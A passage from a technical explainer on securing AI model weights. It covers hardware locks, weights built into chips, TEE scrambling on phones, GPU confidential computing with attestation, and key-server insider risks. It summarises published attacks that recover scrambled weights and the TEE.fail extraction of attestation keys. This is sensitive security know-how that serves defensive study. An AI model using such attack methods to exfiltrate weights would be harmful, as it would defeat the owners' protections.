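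To fix this, they added random noise to the pictures during training so that the model would no longer respond to the substitute pattern. The attacker's accuracy fell to 14.18 per cent, but the owner's also fell, to 78.48 per cent. On traffic signs, the owner's accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for an unprotected model. Few owners would accept such losses to protect a model they want to sell. The improved lock also still uses a pattern that never changes, so someone who sees one prepared picture on an authorised machine may be able to copy the pattern and use it anywhere.

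Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, similarly train a model to work only when certain neurons have fixed values, which serve as passwords. They report that, in their own tests, accuracy fell by about 1 per cent and the lock withstood retraining, pruning and reverse engineering. HPNN had also passed its designers' retraining test before Li and colleagues bypassed it with a different attack.

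These locks have to keep the model's arithmetic working while making the key hard to infer from the results. A standard cipher only has to make the key hard to infer, and cryptographers have spent decades checking that it does. Encrypting the weights with AES and a properly random key is therefore safer, even though the weights become readable while the model runs.

### Models built into the chip

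Taalas, a Canadian company founded in 2023, makes chips with the model's weights built into the circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. The chip is about ten times faster than its nearest competitor, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). The purpose is speed and low cost, not security, and anyone can download this model's weights. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine the technology with its own graphics processors.

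The HC1 reverses the usual hardware binding, because it ties the chip to one model but leaves the model free to run on any suitable machine. If an owner built a secret model into such chips and kept no other copy within a thief's reach, stealing the model would be more like stealing a car. An intruder on the server would find no weights file to copy, and someone who stole a chip could use the model on it but would not automatically have a second copy.

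A thief might still try to read the weights from the circuits. Reading the Megamos Crypto cipher from its chip would have cost about €50,000, but that circuit was far smaller and simpler than one holding eight billion weights. The easier target is probably the file that the manufacturer needs to design the chip. The owner has to protect every copy of that file at the companies involved by other means. The HC1 also accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, which a thief can copy like any other data.

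Size and delay also limit the approach. The HC1 takes up 815 square millimetres, almost as much as Nvidia's H100, to hold a model that is small by current standards. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that Taalas needed 30 chips for DeepSeek's much larger R1. Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) notes that the model in the HC1 dates from July 2024, 19 months before the chip's launch. Open-weight models have recently caught up with the best closed ones in about three months, so an owner facing a delay like the HC1's would have to protect the weights by other means for most of the time they were worth stealing.

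## Encrypted models on phones: reading the weights from memory

Many phone apps contain AI models that run on the phone, for tasks such as recognising a face or reading a bank card. The user's pictures can stay on the phone and the app works without a connection, but the phone's owner also receives a copy of the model. The developer can encrypt that copy with a good cipher and a long random key, but the app has to put the decrypted weights in memory to use the model, and anyone who can read them there doesn't need the key.

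Phones normally stop one app from reading another's memory. This protects users from malicious apps, but it doesn't protect developers from a user who takes full control of their own phone. Like a thief who reads an immobiliser's memory in a workshop, that user can work in private and try as many times as they need.

### A survey of 46,753 apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41 per cent) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone could get the models by downloading and unpacking the app. The share without encryption was 74 per cent on Google Play and 34 per cent in the larger Chinese store.

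The researchers then selected 82 apps that appeared to encrypt their models. They got the AI feature to run in 29 of them and recovered decrypted models from 18 of those, or 62 per cent (the paper gives 66 per cent). They never properly tested many of the other apps, for instance because the feature would not start without a local bank account.

This is only a rough guide to how often encryption fails, because Sun and colleagues favoured widely used models when choosing the Chinese apps. They also deliberately used simple methods and allowed about two hours per app. A more skilled attacker might have extracted models from some of the 11 apps where they failed.

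One lending app encrypted each model, packed the encrypted files together and encrypted the package too. The researchers still recovered the models, because the app had to remove every layer before the phone could use them.

App developers often buy models from specialist suppliers, so one theft can affect many products. The models from those 18 apps appeared in 347 apps altogether. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline, far more than two hours of an attacker's time would cost.

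The survey describes apps from about 2020, and the recovered models it lists were no larger than 20 megabytes. Developers now also put language models with a billion or more weights on phones and laptops. The survey's percentages may no longer hold, but an ordinary processor still needs decrypted weights to run a model.

### Keeping only a secret inside the TEE

Many phones have a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Arm's TrustZone. Running the whole model there would keep the decrypted weights out of the owner's reach. But these TEEs have little memory and usually cannot use the phone's graphics processor (GPU), which runs models much faster. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on a desktop computer, three image models ran 38 to 76 times faster on an unprotected GPU than inside a TEE.

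Researchers have therefore tried splitting the work between the GPU and the TEE. In one common design, the GPU does most of the arithmetic with scrambled weights, while the TEE keeps the secret needed to correct the results.

A small example shows how this works. A model consists of layers, and most layers multiply their inputs by a grid of weights, called a matrix. Suppose one layer has two inputs and produces two scores, one for "cat" and one for "dog". The weights for "cat" are 3 and 4, and those for "dog" are 1 and 2. Each set of weights forms a column of the matrix. The owner doubles the "cat" column to get 6 and 8, triples the "dog" column to get 3 and 6, and then swaps the two columns. For the inputs 1 and 2, the results are:

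| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Real weights | 1×3 + 2×4 = 11 | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 |
| Scrambled weights, on the GPU | 1×3 + 2×6 = 15 | 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| After correction in the TEE | 22 ÷ 2 = 11 | 15 ÷ 3 = 5 |

The right answer is "cat", which scores 11 to 5 for "dog". A thief who has only the scrambled weights gets "dog", by 22 to 15. A real model would pass such errors through dozens of layers.

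If X is the input, W the real weights, D the scaling and Π the reordering, the GPU holds the scrambled weights WDΠ and calculates XWDΠ. The TEE undoes the reordering and then the scaling, which leaves the correct result, XW. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the GPU does 589,824 multiplications for each word or piece of a word, while the TEE does 768 divisions and some rearranging.

This is a form of hardware binding, because copied weights remain scrambled on any machine without the secret. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that relies on reordering. Two of its four aims are to protect the weights after they are copied and to have the TEE authorise each request, whereas an immobiliser checks the key only when the engine starts.

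Scrambling stops a thief who only tries to use or retrain what is on the GPU. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained scrambled models with 1 per cent of the data for their tasks. These models were about 40 per cent accurate on average, compared with 62.5 per cent for an ordinary public model retrained with the same data, so a thief would gain nothing by starting from the scrambled weights.

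### What the exposed part reveals

A better-informed thief can combine the exposed weights with a public model. Companies usually make a phone model by downloading a public one and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. The result still resembles the original, which the thief can also download.

Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of splitting an image model. They assumed the attacker could see everything outside the TEE, had a suitable public model, and could collect the protected model's answers to a set of pictures less than 1 per cent the size of the training set. The attacker then tried to build a copy.

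The main tests covered three models and four sets of pictures, or 12 combinations. The table shows how accurate the copies were for one combination, ResNet18 classifying pictures into 100 categories. The last column, averaged over all 12 combinations, compares the copies' accuracy with what the attacker achieved when the whole model was in the TEE.

| What the TEE protected | Accuracy of the copy, ResNet18 | Average relative to full protection |
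|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 times |
| The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 times |
| The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 times |
| The largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91 times |
| A random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | 79.3% | 3.76 times |
| The steps between layers, with the layers' weights scrambled | 78.5% | 4.28 times |
| The whole model | 15.4% | 1.00 times |

The attacker got most of what an unprotected model would have revealed under all five splits. On average, the scrambling scheme was no better than leaving everything exposed, and the researchers recovered 95 per cent of its scrambled weights.

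Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers fine-tuning the model before dividing it. Fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout the model, so every part contains some of what the owner wants to hide, and any part left unprotected exposes some of it.

Moving more of the model into the TEE helps, but gives up most of the speed. For the four designs that let the developer choose how much to protect, matching full protection against copying required doing an average of 82 to 95 per cent of the calculation inside the TEE. The amount was also hard to predict. With one design, the model AlexNet needed 39 per cent for one set of pictures and 100 per cent for another.

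Their own design, TEESlice, reverses the order. The developer leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small additional pieces, which stay in the TEE. The private data never affect the exposed weights, so an attacker who reads them gets only what anyone could have downloaded. Attackers' copies of TEESlice models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies made under full protection, and the TEE did about 5 per cent of the calculation.

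TEESlice had little effect on the models' own accuracy, but it slowed them down. ResNet18 ran four to six times slower than with no protection, though six to nine times faster than it did entirely inside the TEE.

### Why scrambled language models can still be copied

Language models are much larger than these image classifiers, so developers have more reason to leave their weights on the GPU in scrambled form. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, tested five scrambling schemes on four models, including the language models BERT and GPT-2 and the image model ViT. On average, the copies they made performed 1.67 times as well as copies made under full protection, compared with 1.70 times for copies made with no protection.

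The schemes failed because rescaling and reordering leave too much of each column intact. In the example with the two scores, doubling turned 3 and 4 into 6 and 8, but their ratio is still 3 to 4. Geometrically, the column is longer but points in the same direction. Fine-tuning changes these directions only slightly, so the public original reveals much of what the scrambling is meant to hide. Wang and colleagues compared eight earlier schemes and found that seven did not protect the directions. The eighth did, but its TEE had to do far more work.

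A proposed repair, ArrowCloak, also adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column of weights. If the secret column is 5 and 1, adding twice that to 6 and 8 gives 16 and 10, which changes the ratio from 3:4 to 8:5. In its designers' tests, ArrowCloak reduced the leak to about 10 per cent above the level under full protection, and the model ran 2.83 times faster than it did entirely inside the TEE.

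Wang and colleagues also argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounted to solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies much modern cryptography and that cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that this argument has the logic backwards. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as Learning with Errors is to solve, Wang and colleagues needed to show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also be used to solve Learning with Errors. They had instead rewritten ArrowCloak to look like a Learning with Errors problem, which does not show that it is hard to break, because an easy problem can also be written in the form of a hard one.

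The faulty proof alone doesn't show that ArrowCloak is weak, but Liu and colleagues also broke the scheme itself. Because ArrowCloak adds multiples of the same secret column everywhere, the scrambled weights share a pattern that an attacker can detect and remove. In six tests, they recovered at least 99.92 per cent of the hidden order. Their reconstructed BERT gave the same answer as the original for 99.54 per cent of test sentences. They needed the public original and the scrambled weights, but no answers from the protected model. The calculation took 11.5 seconds on one computer with a professional graphics card.

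Using more secret columns makes the attack less effective but increases the TEE's work. Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off for BERT when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table's last column compares the TEE's correction work with the work of doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

| Secret columns | Copy agrees with the original | Correction work in the TEE |
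|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With two possible answers, 48 per cent agreement is no better than chance, so 512 secret columns do protect the model. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

### Newer designs

Combining several kinds of scrambling has not solved the problem either. Zhou and colleagues attacked the scrambling methods of five published schemes, then a general formula covering any combination of rescaling, reordering and the two usual ways of adding disguises. They tested the attacks on BERT, ViT and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, the larger with 1.5 billion weights. The copies averaged 90.0 to 90.6 per cent accuracy, compared with the 91.1 per cent an attacker would have reached with the unprotected weights.

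One of the five was LoRO. Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported in *LoRO* that copies were only 0.94 times as accurate as those made under full protection, but Zhou and colleagues later found them to be 1.45 times as accurate. The attackers in the later tests knew more, because they combined the public original with several differently scrambled versions of the same weights. LoRO supplies those versions by changing its scrambling regularly, which is meant to improve security.

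Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the columns with one another, and the rows too, so that no exposed column corresponds to a single original column. This reduced the accuracy of the copies their attack produced to 62.2 per cent, about the same as retraining a public model without the scrambled weights. But they tested the defence only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they say they do not claim general security. ArrowCloak had also passed its designers' tests a year before Liu and colleagues broke it.

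Unlike most of these schemes, CoreGuard aims to protect the general abilities of a language model, so that a thief can't use the stolen model as a base for other tasks, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field. But CoreGuard hides the weights by reordering them, and Wang and colleagues list it among the schemes that leave directions exposed. Zhou and colleagues did not test CoreGuard, but their copies of models protected by TransLinkGuard, which also relies on reordering, were 90.6 per cent accurate, which is a good reason to doubt CoreGuard.

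Other designers have returned to keeping the private parts in the TEE. Developers often fine-tune a large model by training only adapters (small sets of extra weights). Putting all the adapters in the TEE follows the same principle as TEESlice, but constantly exchanging data with the GPU slows the model. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore protect only the adapters they judge most useful to a thief. The others also come from private data but remain exposed, so the protection depends on that judgement being right.

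*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma across the field, where schemes with security guarantees are slow and the fast ones are insecure. It proposes a new scrambling design to overcome this dilemma. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to make TrustZone practical for language models on phones. One difficulty is that keeping the weights in protected memory takes up space the phone needs for other things, while removing them after each use slows the next answer.

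### The cost to a thief

Partial protection still makes theft harder. Anyone can unpack an app with an unencrypted model, but copying a scrambled one requires control of the device, the right public model and considerable mathematical skill, which will deter many casual copiers. *MirageNet* (2026) describes the purpose of such schemes as forcing thieves to copy a model from its answers alone, which is slower and more expensive.

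Most of the extra effort, however, goes into working out the attack, which somebody has to do only once for each scheme. After that, a thief with the right software may need only seconds of computing, as Liu and colleagues did for BERT. The difficulty of the first theft may therefore not deter later ones.

Full protection has limits too, because the thief can always start from the public model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a thief could reach 62.5 per cent accuracy without ever seeing the protected weights, against 91.1 per cent with them. Full protection would therefore have lowered the thief's accuracy by about 29 percentage points, whereas the five published schemes lowered it by less than one.

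These attacks on scrambling all rely on a public model related to the protected one. If a company trained its model from scratch and never released a similar one, a thief would have no related model to use, and scrambling might protect the weights better. But TEESlice would not work for that company, because it needs a public model to leave on the GPU. The safer choice would be to run the whole model in protected hardware, which is slow on a phone but more practical on the data-centre GPUs that now have their own TEEs.

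## GPU confidential computing: releasing weights only to a verified machine

Unlike the TEE on a phone, the TEE on a data-centre GPU can run a large model at close to full speed. Nvidia introduced the first commercial GPU TEE with its H100. A model's owner can keep the weights encrypted outside the TEE and send the decryption key only to a machine that has proved what it is and what software it runs. This is the closest working counterpart to the immobiliser for large models.

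### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a report by a security company and the developer of Claude, describes a design for this. It assumes that the attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host computer, the network and the storage. The process has six steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. The decryption key goes to a separate key server. In the earlier toy example, the storage would hold 332 and the key server 915.
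2. The company that runs the machine starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so the company's own software can't read it. Inside is a small program, the loader, which will load the model and answer queries.
3. The loader creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It then obtains a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software it is running and includes the public key. This is the attestation.
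4. The key server checks the signature and compares the statement with its policy, which lists the hardware and software that the owner has approved.
5. If they match, the server encrypts the decryption key with the loader's public key and sends it.
6. The loader recovers the decryption key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the protected boundary.

The statement identifies software by its measurement, a number computed from the program's files that changes if anyone alters them. Suppose the approved loader has the measurement 7F2A. A dishonest operator adds a line that saves a copy of the decrypted weights to disk, and the measurement becomes C913. That number is not in the policy, so the server keeps the key. (Real measurements are much longer.)

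The new key pair protects against replay, as the random challenge does in a car. An attacker who records an old statement and resends it receives a decryption key that only the original loader could unlock.

With Nvidia's chips, both the processor and the GPU have to prove what they are. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. A verifier follows a chain of certificates back to Nvidia, checks with Nvidia whether any have been revoked, and compares the report with Nvidia's reference values. The weights then travel to the GPU over an encrypted connection, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

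| In the data centre | In the car | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The private key in the chip | The secret in the transponder | The verifier needs only the public half, so a thief gains nothing by reading it |
| The signed statement | The transponder's reply to the challenge | The statement also identifies the software. The transponder proves only that the key is genuine |
| The key server and its policy | The immobiliser unit | A car thief takes the immobiliser unit away with the car. The key server can be in another building |
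| The decryption key | The message that allows the engine to start | The message only gives permission. Without the decryption key, the weights are useless |
| Decryption inside the TEE | The return of fuel and spark | Anyone who can read the decrypted weights can copy them |

A separate key server can also record every request. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. A thief who obtained a valid credential could then use it only while the server was online.

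Like an immobiliser, the system normally checks only at the start. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event. If the owner later withdraws approval, a machine that has already loaded the weights can keep using them until it restarts, unless the loader has a way to stop it. The keyless cars that Francillon and colleagues tested likewise kept running when the key was out of range.

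### Proposals and deployments

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the company Mithril Security built a prototype that used TEEs to let a model's owner keep control of it on someone else's machine.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt the weights. It described the technology as "still nascent" and warned that GPU versions would probably have flaws, as CPU versions had.

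The research organisation RAND also recommended confidential computing in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five levels of security. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND attaches three conditions to the use of TEEs at these levels:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
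- The TEE must generate and store the key that encrypts the weights.
- Auditors must check in advance that the code running inside does not leak the weights, and someone must sign that code.

The first condition is the hardest for current GPUs to meet. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists basic physical attacks among the threats that Nvidia's design addresses, such as recording traffic with a device placed on the connection between the processor and the GPU. It treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, but researchers have since used physical access to defeat attestation.

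The physical risk is greatest when a company installs a closed model on a customer's premises, as Google does with Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name such installations as one use for confidential computing, which lets the owner supply the model without revealing the weights. But the customer then has the machine, the encrypted file and plenty of time, like a thief who has towed a car to a garage.

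An owner can also decline to install a model in some places. In its security plan for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments, OpenAI reserves the right to approve access directly and acknowledges that some advanced models may be too risky for certain environments. Withholding a model is a useful precaution because its weights can't leak from a site that never received them.

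Confidential computing is now widely available from cloud companies. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* (2026) lists 11 providers adopting Nvidia's version, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave. According to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services designed to stop their hosts from reading users' data. The author thought OpenAI and Anthropic were probably building such services too.

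These services show that the technology works outside the laboratory. They are weaker evidence that AI companies protect their most valuable weights with it, because many customers use confidential computing to hide their own data from the cloud provider. A company could protect its users' questions this way and still keep an ordinary copy of the weights elsewhere.

### What each generation of chip encrypts

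Data can be exposed on the connection between the processor and the GPU, on the links between GPUs, and in the GPU's own memory. The links between GPUs, which Nvidia calls NVLink, matter because the largest models do not fit on one GPU.

| Nvidia chips | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell for data centres (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Disputed, probably not encrypted |
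| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | One GPU per virtual machine in the 2025 release | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Protected, but whether by encryption is unclear |

The dispute about Blackwell is over whether it encrypts its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, an early Blackwell chip, introduced HBM encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that weights sit in HBM unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that encrypting the memory would slow every access too much.

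*CloakLM* is more likely to be right. It is the later paper, and no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode when *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared. Nvidia's documents also suggest this. In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia (2025) says that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory, but does not say so in the entry for the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur present encryption between GPUs as Blackwell's improvement over Hopper, without mentioning HBM.

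In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises a single protected area for its newest generation, covering 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. Nvidia says the protection includes memory, which could mean either that the memory is encrypted or that only certain programs may read it. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus, but buses connect components, so this doesn't show whether the memory itself is encrypted.

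The difference matters only for some attackers. Access control should stop an intruder who runs programs on the host computer, even if the memory holds readable weights. Someone who could physically probe the memory would get past it, but this would be hard because the memory is inside the same package as the GPU, and opening the package could destroy the chip.

### The cost in speed

The GPU decrypts the weights before using them, so the arithmetic runs as fast as usual. The slowdown comes from encrypting the data and commands that pass between the CPU and the GPU.

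Encryption slows the loading of the model. On early H100 systems, it limited transfers to about 4 gigabytes a second, so filling the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory would take 20 seconds. That is a small delay for a model that then runs for days. Encrypting each new command adds more delay over time, especially if the commands are for small pieces of work.

Nvidia measured how much confidential mode slows its B300 chips when they run Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion weights. In tests with between 4 and 256 requests at once, confidential mode reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 2.0 to 7.5 per cent (4.9 on average) for inputs of 1,024 tokens, and by 1.0 to 3.6 per cent (2.8 on average) for inputs of 8,192.

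Only two of the 14 comparisons reached the 98 per cent of normal performance that Nvidia advertises. Even so, the loss is modest. With a loss of 5 per cent, a company using 1,000 GPUs would need about 53 more to do the same work.

These results also depend on software adapted to confidential mode. Nvidia ran the test with modified versions of the programs SGLang and FlashInfer. One change lets the GPU keep calculating while it copies finished tokens back to the processor, which confidential mode can otherwise prevent. A company using older software may therefore lose more speed than Nvidia did.

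Researchers have also tested older chips. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the H200's performance loss in confidential mode was high for short inputs and small batches, and fell as inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable performance gap between confidential and normal modes on the H100, but the larger of the two models tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

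Developers of phone apps started scrambling the weights because running a whole model inside a TEE was so slow. That reason largely doesn't apply to GPUs that lose only a few per cent of their speed with confidential computing turned on.

### An outside examination of the H100

Most descriptions of how the GPU protects data come from Nvidia. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University tried to check the design independently. They assigned a single H100 to a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD processors, then studied which parts of the chip provide security, how it starts up, and whether data stay protected while moving between the processor and the GPU.

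At startup, components check one another's signed firmware before running it. The GPU and its driver (the software that controls it) then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, so that different kinds of traffic have different keys.

Confidential mode also hides most of the GPU's control registers, small storage locations through which the host computer can inspect and operate the chip. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million positions in both modes. Roughly 333,000 returned a value other than zero in normal mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode.

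In a conference presentation, Gu and colleagues summarised this as hiding 99.78 per cent of control registers. That figure exaggerates how much the protection changed, because it counts every position that returned zero in confidential mode, and most positions had returned only an error in normal mode. The fall from 333,000 to 1,042 is a better measure. Nvidia has not published what all the remaining registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to stay visible.

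They then examined six routes by which data pass between the processor and the GPU:

| Traffic | What they found protected | What they found exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents of commands and replies | Details of the queue, which show the progress of commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents | The time taken, which can reveal the size of larger transfers |
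| Reports of memory errors | The contents | A marker that changes when an error occurs |
| Management of memory shared with the processor | Most commands and signals | Some queue details and completion signals |
| Instructions to erase memory | The instructions against alteration | The instructions themselves and the completion signals |
| CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs | Unknown | Unknown |

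None of this exposed a model's weights. An attacker who controlled the host computer could learn something about what the GPU was doing, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some commands. Signatures should stop the GPU from running altered commands. Gu and colleagues recommended encrypting the remaining details and making the timing less revealing, and reported all their findings to Nvidia.

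The last row matters most for binding, because the weights travel through CUDA. CUDA's code is closed, so the researchers could observe only its interactions with other software. They saw it collect encryption keys and use a standard encryption library. CUDA therefore probably encrypts the weights in transit, but the researchers call their account of how it does so "reasoned speculation".

Much of the rest of the system is just as hard to inspect. Nvidia publishes some of the driver's code but not the firmware inside the GPU, and several security components appear in its public documents only as boxes in a diagram. Its patents give more detail, but in vague legal language, and they attribute attestation to a different component than Nvidia's engineers did in a talk. Gu and colleagues had to infer how the parts work from the messages those parts exchange.

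Nvidia's GPUs use the public cipher AES, which avoids the mistake Megamos Crypto's designers made in relying on a secret one. But a sound cipher doesn't guarantee a secure system, as the carmakers' predictable keys and writable memory showed. Buyers still depend on Nvidia to have built the rest of the system correctly, and mistakes there are harder for outsiders to find before a thief does.

The GPU's security also depends on the processor beside it. The confidential virtual machine holds the weights before sending them to the GPU and has full authority to configure it, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine defeats the protections of both. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of confidential virtual machines, including one from 2026. Manufacturers can correct many such flaws with updates, but a key server then has to refuse machines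 that have not installed them.

### Insiders who control the release policy

An attacker who can change the key server's policy can get the weights without defeating any hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over an administrator's account at the model owner's cloud provider. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy to approve their own request, and asks the server to decrypt the file. The server does so as designed, just as a car accepts a new key that a thief has programmed with workshop equipment.

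An employee with the same authority could do this without breaking in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore count anyone who can edit the policy as someone who can decrypt the weights. To judge how many people could steal a model, an owner has to count the people who may use the key, the administrators who can change the policy, and those who can give others the power to change it.

Where the key server runs affects who can get at the key. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice and may already support attestation checks. But the provider, or someone who takes over the model owner's account there, may be able to get at the key. An owner who builds a separate server no longer has to trust the provider with the key, but has to protect the server and write the checks correctly. A mistake in checking signatures could lead the server to accept a false attestation.

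The server can also run inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. The design is harder to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key. Someone must still decide which software the server will trust. Requiring two people to approve every change would help, because an intruder would have to compromise both.

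None of these arrangements protects copies of the weights that already exist outside the system. Developers usually train a model on ordinary machines, which leaves unencrypted weights there. The owner can destroy those copies afterwards, or train the model inside TEEs as well. Otherwise a thief who finds a leftover copy can use it without a key from the key server.

### Flaws in approved software

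Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. The loader has to decrypt the weights, so if it has a bug that lets an outsider take control, the outsider can make it send the weights out. Its measurement still matches the policy, because the approved version has the bug.

Once the bug is fixed, the owner also has to remove the old version from the policy. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, obtain the key with a genuine attestation, and use the known flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE). Outdated designs can be harder to deal with in cars, because the carmaker may have to replace parts in millions of vehicles, whereas a key server can reject an outdated program within minutes.

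An attacker might also tamper with the loader before the owner approves it, for instance by taking over the computer that builds it from source code. The source code would look harmless to an auditor, and the measurement would match because the owner measured the altered program. One defence is a reproducible build, a process that produces an identical program whenever anyone repeats it. Several parties can then build the loader separately and compare the results. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to alter every build in the same way.

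Keeping the loader small also helps, because every added component may introduce flaws. The same loader can serve many models, so the owner doesn't need to change it for each new one. This makes it practical to examine the loader thoroughly, although the libraries that run large models are big and complicated.

A thief who gets only the encrypted file may keep it, hoping to decrypt it later, perhaps after someone steals the key or finds a weakness in the cipher. This danger is smaller for models than for many other secrets. If open-weight models continue to catch up within months, a file that takes ten years to decrypt will contain a model far worse than those anyone can download. Decrypting it would still matter if the weights revealed something of lasting value, such as private training data.

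### Copying a model through its answers

Confidential computing also does not stop distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. They can collect those answers as an ordinary customer, while the weights stay on an approved machine running approved software.

Distillation requires many answers from the original model and the computing power to train on them, and the resulting imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. It therefore differs from theft of the weights, but it can still reduce the owner's lead. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended the technique as standard.

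An owner can look for distillation by watching for customers who send unusual numbers or patterns of questions. Confidential computing may make this harder. In one version of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the customer encrypts each question so that only the loader can read it. This protects the customer's privacy but prevents the owner from seeing the questions. The owner could put monitoring software inside the TEE, but customers would have to accept it, and it would add code to the program that handles the decrypted weights.

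## TEE.fail: posing as authorised hardware, and the defenders' replies

A key server can only check a signed statement about the machine requesting a model's decryption key, because it cannot inspect the machine itself. A thief who obtains the signing key can therefore sign a statement describing a machine that doesn't exist, and may receive the decryption key. This would be like starting a car with an emulated key, except that the thief imitates an entire approved server.

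In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced that they had taken such signing keys from Intel server processors. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the attack, which needed only physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000. The servers they attacked had all of Intel's security updates.

### Secrets in encrypted memory

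A server's main memory is separate from its processor, and data travel between the two over wiring that anyone holding the machine can reach. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending them out, so a person who records the traffic gets only ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues say a hobbyist could carry out an attack that records this traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, and some projects that relied on TEEs had argued that only a specialised laboratory could carry out such an attack.

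TEE.fail exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data in the same memory location always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a location holds the number 37, which the processor encrypts as 82. If the program changes the number to 50, the ciphertext changes too, and if the number goes back to 37, the ciphertext goes back to 82. An observer who can't decrypt 82 still learns that the old value has returned. If the encryption varied each time, 37 might appear as 82 once and as 15 the next time, and the observer couldn't tell from the ciphertexts that the value had returned.

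The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys without breaking the cipher itself, AES. The fault lay in how the manufacturer used the cipher, as with the immobilisers that used predictable keys.

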